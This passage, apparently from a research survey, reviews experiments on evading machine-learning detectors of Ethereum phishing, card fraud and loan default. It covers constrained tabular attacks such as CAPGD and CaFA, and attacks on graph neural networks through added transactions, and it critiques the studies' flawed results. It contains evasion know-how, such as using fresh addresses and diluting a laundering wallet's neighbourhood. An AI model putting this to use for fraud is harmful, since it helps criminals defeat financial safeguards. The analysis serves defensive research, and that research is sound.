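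The decision tree's overall accuracy fell to about 10%, far below the 80% it would get by labelling every transaction harmless. Harmless transactions make up four fifths of the test set, so the tree must have mislabelled at least seven in eight of them. So many false alarms could make a detector useless, but they are the opposite of evasion, in which malicious transactions are labelled harmless. The 2024 version gives the tree's phishing recall as 0.75%, and the 2025 version gives it as 0.75. The 2025 figure fits the overall accuracy better, and it would mean that the tree still caught three quarters of the phishing.

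### Which of these changes could a phisher make?

A transaction labelled "phishing" may be a victim's payment to the phisher or the phisher's own transfer of the proceeds. The phisher has much less control over the victim's payment.

A phisher can easily delay a transaction when they are the sender. But a transaction sent a day later is also recorded thousands of blocks later, and the experiment changed the timestamp without changing the block height. The edited rows therefore pair a block from one day with a timestamp from another, which no real transaction does. An actual delay could have a larger or smaller effect.

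Changing the receiver at random defeats the purpose of the theft. The money would go to a stranger in the first dataset, and in the second it would be permanently lost because nobody holds the private key for a random string. The second test is still a fair approximation of a phisher switching to a fresh address, since a model has no basis for distinguishing that address from a random string when both are new to it. The first test is a poorer approximation because the substitute addresses already appeared in the data, often in harmless transactions.

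The sender address is harder to change. The phisher does not choose it when the victim is paying, and to move the proceeds from a new address, the phisher must first transfer them there in another public transaction.

A phisher can ask a victim for a slightly different sum. Adding a little ether to a contract call that carries none is less reliable, because a contract function rejects ether unless its developer has allowed for it. Senders control gas price more freely than any other field, but changing it had the least effect in the tests on financial fields, lowering the forest's phishing recall from 56% to 48%. Changing the value lowered recall to 27%. Some attacks on the second dataset also altered the total gas used so far in the block, which depends on other users' transactions.

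### Had the models seen the answers?

The counts in the tables for the first dataset add up to 23,472, the size of the whole dataset. A test set of one fifth would have about 4,700 rows. So either the tables include the models' training rows, or the 23,472 transactions are the test portion of a larger dataset.

The second explanation fits the numbers. Alghuried and Mohaisen presented *Phishing in Wonderland*, a framework for judging phishing detectors, at a security conference in 2026. They report that the dataset's compilers began with 5,448 phishing and 79,216 harmless records, then duplicated the phishing records until they had 38,143. That makes 117,359 records in total, a fifth of which is 23,472.

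Either way, the models had an unfair advantage. If the compilers made about seven copies of each phishing record and then split the data at random, nearly every phishing record in the test portion had an identical copy in the training portion. This would explain why all three models began with a phishing recall of 100%. It also makes the attack results harder to interpret, because any edit makes a record differ from the copy the model memorised, and that alone may cause part of the drop. Alghuried and Mohaisen found that leaving out the duplication lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 18%.

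Another concern is that the models may have received the label as an input from the second dataset. It has fields stating whether the sender and the receiver are each a phisher, a scammer or neither, and the 2025 paper lists these fields among its features and merges them into one. The results suggest that the models had no access, or only partial access, to the label. A decision tree with access to the category would make almost no mistakes, but the paper's tree missed 3% of phishing transactions before the attack and classified 325 of them as harmless afterwards. The merged field may instead have been the label the models had to predict. Audits of Bitcoin data, covered later, deal with less obvious leaks.

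The dates are a more serious problem. In the second dataset, the baseline scores differ between groups of fields, which suggests that the researchers trained a separate model on each group. If so, a forest given only the timestamp and block number caught 91% of phishing transactions. Alghuried and Mohaisen found something similar in the first dataset, where time and block height alone gave an AUC of 0.97 (the probability that the model ranks a random phishing record above a random harmless one). These models had learned when the phishing in the dataset took place. This works when old data is split randomly for training and testing, but future transactions will all be later than the training data. A tree puts all such dates on the same side of its last threshold, so the detector could soon fail even if nobody tries to evade it.

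### What survives these objections

The finding on fresh addresses is the most convincing. A detector that takes raw addresses as input works partly as a list of known offenders, and a new account is not on that list. Opening one is free, and the phisher still keeps the stolen money. In the second dataset, this change reduced detection to zero in all three models.

The experiments also show that high accuracy on unaltered records does not imply robustness. The forest was 99% accurate, but it depended so heavily on the value field that one uniform change disabled it. Testing whether a phisher could produce that change requires an experiment in which the attacker has to send real transactions.

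The study gives no reliable estimate of how often phishers would succeed against a working detector. The baselines are too high, the edits don't account for side effects, and phishing usually makes up far less than a third of a real detector's input. When Alghuried and Mohaisen tested a decision tree on a sample of 30,000 accounts that included 103 phishers, it found only 9% of the phishers, so most had no need to evade it.

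### Choosing features that are hard to fake

Alghuried and Mohaisen sort features by how easily an attacker can manipulate them. They call four "prone" to manipulation: time, the number of transactions, the number of trading partners and the direction of payments. Amounts, addresses, balances and gas are "susceptible", meaning an attacker can change them but may leave signs of the change. They rate only block numbers and the record of successful transactions as "resilient", because nobody can rewrite a confirmed block.

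The last category fails to distinguish past transactions from new ones. Nobody can alter the block number of a past transaction, but anyone can choose roughly which block a new one enters by waiting to submit it. Block height and time have a correlation of 0.99 in the paper's data, so if one is easy to manipulate, the other is too.

The experiments tested a decision tree and a nearest-neighbours classifier. Randomly shuffling the timestamps cut the recall of nearest neighbours from 95% to 50%, but the tree's recall fell only from 100% to 95%. A phisher could not shuffle timestamps this freely, because doing so moves some payments into the past. Replacing senders with newly generated addresses lowered the classifiers' recall to 92% and 91%. The published results for changing the attached data and for changing the value are identical in all ten numbers, so at least one set is probably an error.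 These results also cannot come from the same mix of records as the baseline. Nearest neighbours reportedly missed 68% of phishing records while keeping 94% accuracy. That is impossible when a third of the records are phishing, as in the baseline, but possible on the original records, of which about 6% are phishing.

The 2025 paper recommends that detectors rely on time and address features, which it calls the most resistant, and combine them with financial ones. But on its second dataset, changing either the timestamps or the addresses reduced phishing recall to zero. The paper also does not build a detector from the recommended features and attack it. *Fishing for Phishers* (2025) similarly argues for behavioural features, such as how often and on which days an address sends transactions, which it says are harder to fake than raw amounts. That may be true for a person using a wallet by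 hand, but a phisher can script transactions to follow a chosen schedule.

### Retraining on altered records

The 2025 paper's other defence is adversarial training on a mix of original and altered records. Under a one-day delay, accuracy rose from 95% to 98% for the forest and from 83% to 94% for nearest neighbours. Under the uniform value change, the forest's accuracy recovered from 69% to 99%.

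For the second dataset, Alghuried and colleagues report accuracies of 98% to 99% after retraining. In the test aimed at phishing, the retrained random forest misclassified no phishing transactions as harmless, while the decision tree misclassified 1.75% and nearest neighbours 9.7%. However, the comparison of results before and after retraining mixes two attacks. The earlier figures come from the rule-based attack, which changed addresses, and they use the wrong denominator. The later figures come from retraining with the gradient method, which did not change addresses. The paper therefore does not show that retraining protects against an attacker who uses a new address.

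The retrained models were also tested on the same kinds of change used to retrain them, and the tables again include the whole first dataset, so some altered test records may have been in the training data. A phisher who knew that the defender had trained on delays of up to a day could wait a week. Testing against an attacker who adapts to the new model in this way would be much more informative, but the 2025 paper leaves more complex attacks to future work.

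### Invented accounts

A researcher can also generate malicious records from scratch. In *Detecting Malicious Accounts showing Adversarial Behavior in Permissionless Blockchains*, Agarwal, Thapliyal and Shukla (2021) used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates records and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. As training proceeds, the generated records become harder to distinguish. The real records were 2,946 accounts that the website Etherscan had flagged as malicious by December 2019, each described by 59 features. The network produced 3,150 artificial accounts covering the six most common types of offence.

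The detectors were trained only on real accounts. The table shows the share of malicious accounts that four of the detectors caught. The last column covers 1,736 real accounts, most of which Etherscan flagged in the following six months.

| Detector | Real accounts held back for testing | Generated accounts | Real accounts from the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 66% | 54% | 0% |
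| Gradient boosting | 72% | 38% | 0.6% |
| Decision tree | 71% | 67% | 4% |
| Neural network | 83% | 95% | 25% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the neural network is robust to adversarial attack. The experiment does not support this, because the generator was trained to imitate known offenders rather than to fool a detector. A good detector should therefore recognise its output, and the neural network detected the imitations more easily than the originals. It also flagged about 10% of harmless accounts, compared with 1% for the forest. The generated accounts are lists of feature values with no underlying transactions, so the researchers could not test a graph neural network on them.

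Adding 1% of the generated accounts, about 32 records, to the training data raised the forest's recall on generated accounts from 54% to 94%. Such a large gain from so few records suggests that the generated accounts share some quirk of the generator that the forest could learn to detect, and that real offenders' accounts would not have.

The later accounts are the more worrying result, although they were not an attack. Ordinary change over six months harmed these detectors far more than the generated accounts did, and the random forest caught none of the later accounts. Some of the failure reflects a change in the types of crime, since accounts from the theft at the Upbit exchange made up 4% of the original malicious accounts and 40% of the later ones. The data don't show whether any of the account holders were trying to avoid detection.

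### Detectors that learn without labels

All the models attacked in these experiments were trained on labelled examples. Alghuried and Mohaisen review work that uses one-class models and autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress and rebuild ordinary records and can flag those they rebuild badly. They do not attack either type, or isolation forests. There is little evidence on how well unsupervised blockchain detectors resist evasion, and results for supervised models may not carry over. A fresh address helps a phisher evade a model that has memorised old ones, but an isolation forest working on payment patterns does not rely on addresses. Padding an account with routine payments might work better there. An autoencoder, unlike a tree, has gradients, so an attacker with full access could use the fast gradient sign method on it directly.

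Evidence is just as scarce for detectors that protect the blockchain network itself. Alghuried and colleagues mention one study of spam attacks that flood the Bitcoin network with transactions, and another that detected malicious mining of the cryptocurrency Monero from internet traffic. By their account, both studies used generative networks to produce realistic training data for the detector. They report no evasion rate for either study.

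## Experiments on fraud tables that enforce the rules a valid record must obey

Many of the edited Ethereum records could not exist because, for example, they combine one day's block number with another day's timestamp. Researchers who work on bank payments, loans and network security have built attacks that keep each altered record valid, but their data include no blockchain records. Most of these attacks also produce only a list of feature values, without the payment or program those values would describe.

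### One round of a constrained attack

Lending Club, a US lender, published records of its loans, and several experiments use them. One column holds the monthly instalment, which follows from three others:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Here *r* is the monthly interest rate and *t* is the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. An attack borrowed from image classification changes each column separately, so it might set the amount to $9,500 and the instalment to $340. No loan at that rate and term can have both values, and the lender's software could reject the record before it reaches the model.

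A constrained attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and propose a small change to each column.
2. Cancel the change to any column the attacker cannot touch, such as a credit bureau's records.
3. Shrink the change if it exceeds the budget.
4. Repair the record. For a $9,500 loan on the same terms, the instalment becomes $315.54.

The next round starts from the repaired record, so the attack takes the repair into account. The new instalment is a side-effect feature.

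Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, developed a widely used version called CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent). It accepts rules about which columns can change, what range and type of value each may hold, and how columns relate. Each rule ω becomes a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from obeying it. The attack then maximises

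L′(x) = L(f(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

The repair step overwrites any column that must equal a formula. The penalty handles other relations, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

An earlier attack used the same penalty but rarely succeeded, partly because its step size shrank on a fixed schedule. CAPGD starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one. The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, because a search from a single starting point can get stuck among invalid records.

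The table below shows the accuracy of five neural networks designed for tabular data. Each cell gives the percentage before any attack, after CAPGD, and after a combined attack that runs CAPGD and then a slower search. The third percentage comes from a larger test in *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), on models with almost identical accuracy before the attack.

| Data | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
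|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 94, 11, 9 | 94, 13, 11 | 93, 56, 50 | 93, 73, 58 | 93, 19, 11 |
| Lending Club loans | 70, 27, 8 | 68, 0, 0 | 67, 3, 2 | 66, 56, 54 | 67, 6, 0 |
| Botnet traffic | 95, 95, 95 | 98, 98, 94 | 95, 95, 41 | 95, 95, 95 | 96, 96, 0 |

On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, CAPGD found no successful attack on any model. The combined attack reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero, so testing with CAPGD alone would have made TabNet look safe when it was not. The combined attack runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA, an order that *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attributes to CAPGD being faster. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that best fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules.

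### Learning the rules from data

CAPGD uses rules written by hand, but *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from the training data with a database tool. Each learned rule is a denial constraint, a set of conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. Suppose a bank's table includes a client who had never been contacted before, so the past outcome is "unknown". A rule could forbid any new record from having the same number of past contacts as that client but a different outcome. The tool allows a violation rate of up to 1%, so that a few malformed rows do not eliminate a useful rule. CaFA then ranks the rules and keeps the best 5,000.

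The attack has two stages. The first is a gradient attack that scales its steps to each column's range, rounds whole-number columns and keeps each categorical value a valid category. A single small step cannot turn "married" into "single", so this stage adds up the gradient for each category over many steps and switches to the category with the largest total. In the second stage, a logic solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) changes as few columns as it can to make the record obey the learned rules.

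CaFA measures the attacker's effort in two ways. It limits the change in each numerical column to one thirtieth of that column's range, and it tries to reduce the number of columns changed. To do the latter, it runs the gradient attack, scores each column by

pᵢ = gᵢδᵢ / Rᵢ

and freezes the column with the lowest score before running the attack again. Here *g* is the gradient, δ the change and *R* the column's range, so a low score marks a change that contributed little. On a table of phishing websites with ten columns, this lowered the average number of columns changed in successful attacks from 5.5 to 3.1. Neither measure is a price in money, unlike the costs that Kireev and colleagues used.

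Repairing a record so that it obeys the rules can undo the evasion. On the phishing table, CaFA's first stage fooled a neural network on 94% of records, but only 47% both fooled it and obeyed the rules. After the solver's repairs, 64% fooled the network and 59% did both. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the network on every record, but only 0.3% of its records were valid. CaFA's rate of valid successes was lower on a bank marketing table (27%) and an income table (32%). These rates include records that the models misclassified before the attack, which were 11% of the bank table.

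The quality of the rules affects the result as much as the quality of the attack. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, which concluded that rules protect models, used an older algorithm to learn its rules. With that algorithm's rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues succeeded on 88% of phishing records, compared with 60% in the earlier work, so a weak attack explains part of the protection it reported. But the older rules are also easy to satisfy. When the researchers corrupted records in the bank table, those rules caught 8% of the corruptions, while CaFA's caught 75%. CaFA's success rate on that table fell from about 78% to 30% as its rules improved. However, 12% of genuine bank records break at least one of CaFA's rules, so the rules are sometimes too strict.

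Ben-Tov and colleagues also took 11 phishing websites from a public archive, computed evasive feature values and tried to edit the pages by hand to match. About 55% of the sites evaded the detector. One needed a web address with one more character and one fewer digit, plus an email function in code that never runs. Using the learned rules did not increase the number of pages the researchers could build, but changing fewer columns did. The tool that learned the rules compared each column only with the same column in other records, so it could not directly express a rule such as two percentages adding up to no more than 100.

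### The same attack under three protocols

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the result changes with how the rules are handled. They ran CAPGD on the same neural network with the same budget under three protocols. The first ignores the rules, and the second runs the same attack but discards invalid records afterwards. The third enforces the rules in every round, and they ran it in two versions, one with repairs alone and one with frozen columns as well.

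The benchmark uses four public datasets:

- CCFD has 284,807 card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. Its columns are anonymised, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them.
- IEEE-CIS has 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent.
- LCLD has 1,340,968 Lending Club loans, of which 20% ended in default.
- Sparkov has 1,296,675 simulated card payments, 0.6% of them fraudulent.

The researchers sampled a tenth of each dataset and set aside a fifth of the sample for testing. Each attack cell in the table below shows PR-AUC, then the number of valid records whose classification changed, averaged over three runs.

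| Data | PR-AUC before attack | Rules ignored | Filtered afterwards | Repaired in every round | Repaired, with columns frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598, 0 | 0.598, 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075, 0 | 0.433, 0 | 0.079, 93.7 | 0.412, 4.3 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105, 3.7 | 0.306, 3.7 | 0.105, 2,071.0 | 0.105, 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005, 0 | 0.626, 0 | 0.440, 17.0 | 0.501, 13.0 |

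On the loan data, filtering out invalid records after the attack leaves 3.7 successes, while enforcing the rules during the attack produces 2,832.3, though the model is equally weak in both tests. An attack that ignores the instalment formula almost never satisfies it by accident, so the filter discards about 99.9% of its successes. Real borrowers don't have this problem, because the lender calculates the instalment from the amount they request. A low count after filtering is therefore little evidence of how well the model would resist a borrower who knows which answers to change.

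On the loan data, freezing the lender's and credit bureau's columns increased the number of successful attacks that produced valid records. The published rates imply that the attack changed about 2,830 classifications with or without frozen columns. All of those records were valid when the columns were frozen, but about a quarter broke some rule when they were not, because the repair step corrected only the instalment. The network evidently relied on answers that borrowers control, such as the loan amount and stated income.

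The IEEE-CIS result was the opposite. Repairing the categories produced 93.7 valid successes, but freezing the columns that a fraudster cannot edit reduced this to 4.3, and PR-AUC returned almost to its original level. Zeng and colleagues explain that much of the dataset's predictive information is in columns that the payment platform controls.

The attack on IEEE-CIS was also weaker than a real fraudster's. The software stores each card brand as a separate column containing 0 or 1, and the repair sets the largest value to 1. The budget allows each value to move by only 0.1, so Visa can fall to 0.9 and Mastercard can rise to 0.1, but the repair then restores Visa. The simulated fraudster can therefore never switch card brands, although Kireev and colleagues assumed that a fraudster can obtain a different card type. The same restriction applies to the categories in Sparkov.

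The loan count includes every valid record whose classification changed, so some of the 2,832 may be good loans that the attack made look bad, which no borrower would want. The contrast with 3.7 still holds because both protocols count successes in the same way.

### Tree models and black-box attacks

CAPGD cannot test XGBoost's robustness because decision trees give the attack no useful gradient, so an unchanged score means only that the attack did nothing. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared model families using Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses the model's outputs to decide which to keep. Their ensemble averages the predictions of the neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression. Each cell gives PR-AUC first with the rules ignored and then after filtering.

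| Data | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651, 0.651 | 0.774, 0.774 | 0.728, 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109, 0.432 | 0.037, 0.548 | 0.063, 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121, 0.305 | 0.179, 0.360 | 0.139, 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003, 0.625 | 0.109, 0.678 | 0.074, 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first when the attack ignores the rules and last after filtering. On the loan data, the top-ranked model changes from XGBoost to the ensemble. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the choice of protocol can determine which model a bank selects.

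The filtered rankings, however, are close to the rankings before any attack. The neural network's filtered scores on IEEE-CIS, LCLD and Sparkov are all within 0.003 of its original scores. None of the IEEE-CIS records attacked with CAPGD was valid, so discarding them should have left nothing to score, yet the filtered PR-AUC is exactly the original 0.433. The software probably put the unaltered records back, which would explain the similar rankings. A bank using the filtered column would choose the model that is most accurate without an attack and might mistake it for the most robust one. The benchmark has no Square Attack results with the rules enforced during the attack, so it doesn't show which model family best resists a realistic black-box attacker.

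A single black-box attack is also not enough to test robustness. On the CCFD card payments, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack. Under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final decisions, it fell to 0.002, about the score of random guessing. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, and the CCFD test sets contain only about ten frauds each, but the gap is wide enough to make the Square Attack score poor evidence of robustness. MOEVA also works on tree models and can enforce rules, but Zeng and colleagues leave comparing against it to future work.

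### Which defences held

Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on the three datasets with rules. When the attack had to obey the rules and leave the frozen columns unchanged, adversarial training raised PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loan data, slightly above the undefended network's score before any attack. The gains were smaller on IEEE-CIS (0.412 to 0.453) and Sparkov (0.501 to 0.577), where the restricted attack had done less damage. Adversarial training made no clear difference on CCFD.

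Zeng and colleagues also tried clipping any value more than three standard deviations from the average. This never helped, and it lowered the score on Sparkov to 0.326. The attack moves each numerical value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so clipping will rarely affect the change.

The ensemble had the best score on CCFD, 0.794, but scored only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS, which is no better than guessing. The drop is surprising because the same restrictions barely affected the neural network on its own. However, the list of experiments includes no restricted version of Square Attack, and CAPGD cannot follow a gradient through the ensemble's trees, so the results may not be directly comparable.

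Adversarial training can also destroy a detector's accuracy on ordinary records. Simonetto and colleagues found that it raised one network's accuracy on attacked phishing addresses from 58% to 90%, but reduced TabNet's accuracy on ordinary botnet records from 96% to 0.2%. They also tried adding synthetic training records from six generators, and none was best in every case. A simple method that mixes columns from two records of the same class often did better than more elaborate ones.

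### Success against inconspicuous change

An altered record may evade one model and still look odd to an auditor or a second detector. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared five white-box attacks by success and visibility. It tested them on 11 general datasets, covering subjects from incomes to wine quality, against logistic regression and three neural networks. It measured visibility by how far the record moved, how many columns changed, how often the result was a statistical outlier, and how much the attack altered columns that normally vary little.

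The fast gradient sign method and its two iterative variants, including projected gradient descent, had high success rates but made conspicuous changes. On the income data, nearly all their altered records were outliers. DeepFool, which estimates the nearest point where the model's answer changes and moves just past it, produced outliers in 20% to 46% of cases and had the best overall balance between success rate and inconspicuous changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises both the distance from the original record and the model's confidence, made even smaller changes but often failed to fool the model.

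Part of this trade-off comes from the settings. He and colleagues let the three gradient-sign attacks change every column by up to 30% of its range, and the one-step version is designed to use all of it. Their overall visibility score is also a harmonic mean of four measures, where lower values mean a less visible change. A harmonic mean is pulled towards the lowest value, so an attack can score well overall with one excellent result and three poor ones.

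The attacks did not enforce any validity rules. Projected gradient descent altered about half of the category columns, and its random starting point is a simpler explanation for this than the ability to work with categories that He and colleagues infer. Random noise raises about half of the zeros in these columns and lowers the rest, and clipping returns the negative values to zero. The resulting record describes someone as partly married and partly single. An inconspicuous change may still be impossible, so whether an auditor would accept these records would depend on checks the benchmark left out.

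### Training on impossible examples

Valid attacks are slow to generate, so adversarial training on them takes a lot of computing. Impossible examples are faster to generate, and a defender could save much of that computing if training on them also stopped realistic attacks. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. The table gives the percentage of realistic attacked examples that each model still classified correctly.

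| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 12 | 19 | 43 |
| Text: news topics | 16 | 17 | 26 |
| Botnet traffic: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic: Rbot | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic: Virut | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76 | 77 | 95 |

For text, the attack that needs little compute misspells words, while the realistic one replaces them with synonyms. Training on misspellings helped a little, but quadrupling the number of misspelled examples did not close the gap. Both attacks shift the model's internal representations of sentences in similar directions, but the synonym attack covers a wider range of sentences.

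For botnet detection, training on examples that all broke the rules of network traffic worked as well as training on valid ones. The attacks that generated the two sets relied most heavily on the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443, so learning to resist one also protected against the other. Training on the invalid examples, which take less compute to generate, also preserved more of the model's accuracy on unmodified data. The attack that generated the valid examples still changes only feature values, although it is designed to keep them consistent with possible traffic.

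Training on quickly generated examples gave almost no protection against the malware attack, which edits real programs and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the model on examples from MOEVA that obeyed every rule they had written for the feature table. That version caught 76% of the attacked malware, no more than the original model. Using four times as many examples made no difference. Only the realistic examples helped, and each took about 45 seconds to generate, compared with two thousandths of a second for the fastest method.

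The size and direction of the changes explain much of the failure. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each attack moved a file by the distance to the nearest harmless file. The average ratio was about 0.02 for the table-based attacks and 42 for the realistic one. A few extreme files may account for much of the 42, because the ratios for the realistic attack had a spread of 629. The results table lists that spread beside MOEVA, but it can only belong to the realistic attack. The realistic attack also moved files in a different direction, mainly by changing the lists of system functions they import.

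This casts doubt on the claim by Simonetto and colleagues in *TabularBench* that all their malware models are completely robust, which they based on accuracy staying at 92% or higher under the combined attack. On the same malware dataset, with the same 24,222 features, the attack that edited real files got about a quarter of previously detected malware past a random forest. The models differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but the neural networks in *TabularBench* may have looked robust because the combined attack was allowed only small changes.

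### Applying the rules to a ledger

In a blockchain account's record, the mean transfer multiplied by the number of transfers must equal the total, a rule similar to the instalment formula. An attack that ignores this rule would produce mostly impossible accounts, and filtering them out would make a detector look safer than it is. CAPGD could repair the mean after each step. Its rules can also refer to a record's original values, so a researcher could require that the number of transfers and the total received never fall. CaFA would not find that requirement by itself, because it compares different accounts rather than the same account before and after an attack.

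The protection that frozen columns gave on IEEE-CIS is less likely to carry over to blockchain detectors. A payment platform can use private risk scores that a fraudster cannot edit. Many blockchain detectors use counts, amounts and times from the public ledger, and a suspect can change many of those by sending more transactions. These detectors may be more like the Lending Club model, which relied on information the applicant supplies. A detector that also uses private data from a cryptocurrency exchange would be closer to IEEE-CIS.

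The experiments on loan applications and card payments also treat each row as independent, an assumption that fails for Ethereum accounts. A borrower can change the requested amount without altering anyone else's application, but a payment between two accounts changes both of their rows, and repairing one row at a time does not keep the two consistent.

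## Experiments on Ethereum account graphs where the attacker must send transactions

A GNN scores an account partly from its neighbours, so an offender can change the score by altering the neighbourhood while barely changing the account itself. Experiments on Ethereum graphs have tested this since 2021. In the most recent, the simulated attacker can make only changes that a real account holder could sign and pay for.

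### How a GNN combines an account with its neighbours

A GNN represents each account as a list of numbers and updates that list in rounds. The background chapter of *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* gives the general form of one round:

new hᵥ = UPDATE(hᵥ, AGGREGATE({hᵤ : u ∈ N(v)}))

Here *hᵥ* represents account *v*, and N(v) is the set of accounts that have traded with it. AGGREGATE must give the same result regardless of the neighbours' order, so designers often use a sum, a mean or a maximum. GNN designs differ mainly in this step.

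Plain averaging gives equal weight to the account and each of its neighbours. The widely used graph convolutional network does nearly the same, but adjusts for how many neighbours each account has.

GraphSAGE averages a random sample of an account's neighbours, up to a fixed number. It then combines the average with the account's own representation, using separate weights for each. Sampling is meant to save memory on large graphs, because the number of accounts within reach grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

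GATv2 is an attention network, which learns how much weight each neighbour deserves. It computes a raw score *e* for each neighbour from the representations of both accounts, then turns the raw scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of u = exp(eᵤ) / (sum of exp(e) over the whole neighbourhood)

A toy graph shows how the three detectors respond to one added neighbour. Suppose the only feature is the share of incoming money that an account forwards within an hour. A laundering wallet and the four wallets it trades with each have a value of 0.8. Each detector flags scores above 0.7. The launderer then sends the wallet a payment from an old savings account whose value is 0. The payment is too small to noticeably change the wallet's own value.

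Under plain averaging, the score falls from 0.8 to 4.0/6, or 0.67, and the wallet evades detection.

The toy GraphSAGE gives half its weight to the wallet itself and half to the average of two sampled neighbours. The savings account has a 40% chance of being in the sample. The score is 0.6 if the account is sampled and stays at 0.8 otherwise. The average score over all possible samples is 0.72.

For the attention network, suppose the five original accounts, including the wallet itself, each have a raw score of 0. If the savings account gets a raw score of 2, it receives 60% of the total weight and the wallet's score drops to 0.32. If it gets −2, it receives less than 3% and the wallet's score barely changes.

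| Savings accounts added | Plain averaging | GraphSAGE, average over samples | Attention, raw score 2 | Attention, raw score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

Attention can therefore be the most or the least robust of the three, depending on whether the attacker can find a neighbour to which the network gives a large weight. The search is fairly easy because the attacker can pay any of the millions of existing accounts and needs only one that works.

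The difference is larger for a busy account. If the wallet started with 40 neighbours instead of four, the launderer would need six savings accounts to evade plain averaging and 14 to bring GraphSAGE's average score below the threshold. One would still be enough against the attention network if its raw score were 2.

Some detectors choose which neighbours to read by rank instead of at random. *Phishing Fraud Detection on Ethereum using Graph Neural Network* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes one that can rank an account's neighbours by the amount transferred and keep only the top few. On the paper's smallest network, with 20,000 accounts and 131,189 links, the formula keeps 14 neighbours per account. An account with fewer neighbours keeps them all, so even a tiny payment from a savings account would count. To influence the score of a busier account, the attacker would have to send it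 more than its 14th-largest neighbour had. That takes capital, but the attacker keeps the money if they own both accounts. The detector then averages over every account it has kept, so adding ordinary accounts can also dilute the suspect account's contribution.

### The earlier attacks

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021) ran the first of these tests as a side experiment in *TEGDetector*, a paper about a new detector. They added random transactions among the addresses one and two payments away from 200 verified phishing addresses. The accuracy of existing detectors fell by 25% to 50%. The accuracy of the new detector, which splits an account's history into ten time slices and learns how much weight to give each, fell by 13%.

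Random additions are a weak attack because they are not chosen to fool the model. They also give the attacker too much power, since many of a phisher's neighbours are victims and a phisher cannot make one victim pay another. The experiment therefore shows that these detectors are sensitive to changes around an account, including many that the account's owner could never make.

The 13% figure is also hard to trust. TEGDetector's input for each address includes two numbers that record whether the address is a known phisher. If the address under test keeps its own entry, the input contains part of the answer, which the attacker cannot change by adding transactions.

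In *Hide and Seek*, Wen, Fang and colleagues (2023) built a general phishing detector from engineered features (quantities that a person chose to compute from the transaction network). They then attacked it with a framework that combines four hiding strategies with greedy selection, and concluded that the detector was "rather fragile".

A greedy search tries each available change, keeps the one that lowers the detector's score most, and repeats this on the altered account. With 1,000 possible transactions and a limit of three, that takes about 3,000 runs of the detector, whereas checking every set of three would take about 166 million. The method needs only the detector's scores, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. However, it never accepts a first change that has no effect by itself, so it may stop too early when a tree's score doesn't move until two features have both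 crossed their thresholds.

Wen and colleagues' result concerns engineered features, and there was some reason to hope GNNs would do better. *Facilitating Feature and Topology Lightweighting* (2024) tested detectors on an Ethereum graph while reducing the number of account features from 29 to 9. The accuracy of GNNs fell by only 1% to 2%, while LightGBM's fell by as much as 6% when features were removed at random and 12% when the most important ones were removed.

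The GNNs probably did better because information from neighbours partly replaced the missing data. But an offender, who cannot delete a column from the defender's table, can add neighbours, and a model that relies on neighbours to fill gaps may be more vulnerable to that.

### Choosing transactions that can be sent

Frankart and colleagues built their attack around the need to send transactions. They call the attacker's task an inverse feature-mapping problem, because the attacker must find valid, paid transactions that produce the desired feature values. The attack uses the GNN's gradients to help choose those transactions.

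An attacker who can't follow gradients directly can still use them to compare possible payments. In a small example, a wallet has sent four payments averaging 2 ETH, all to one recipient. At these values, the detector's score falls by 0.02 for each extra payment, rises by 0.06 for each extra ETH in the average payment, and falls by 0.05 for each new recipient. The attacker lists some payments the wallet could make and uses these rates to estimate how each would change the score.

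| Possible payment | Change in average | New recipients | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
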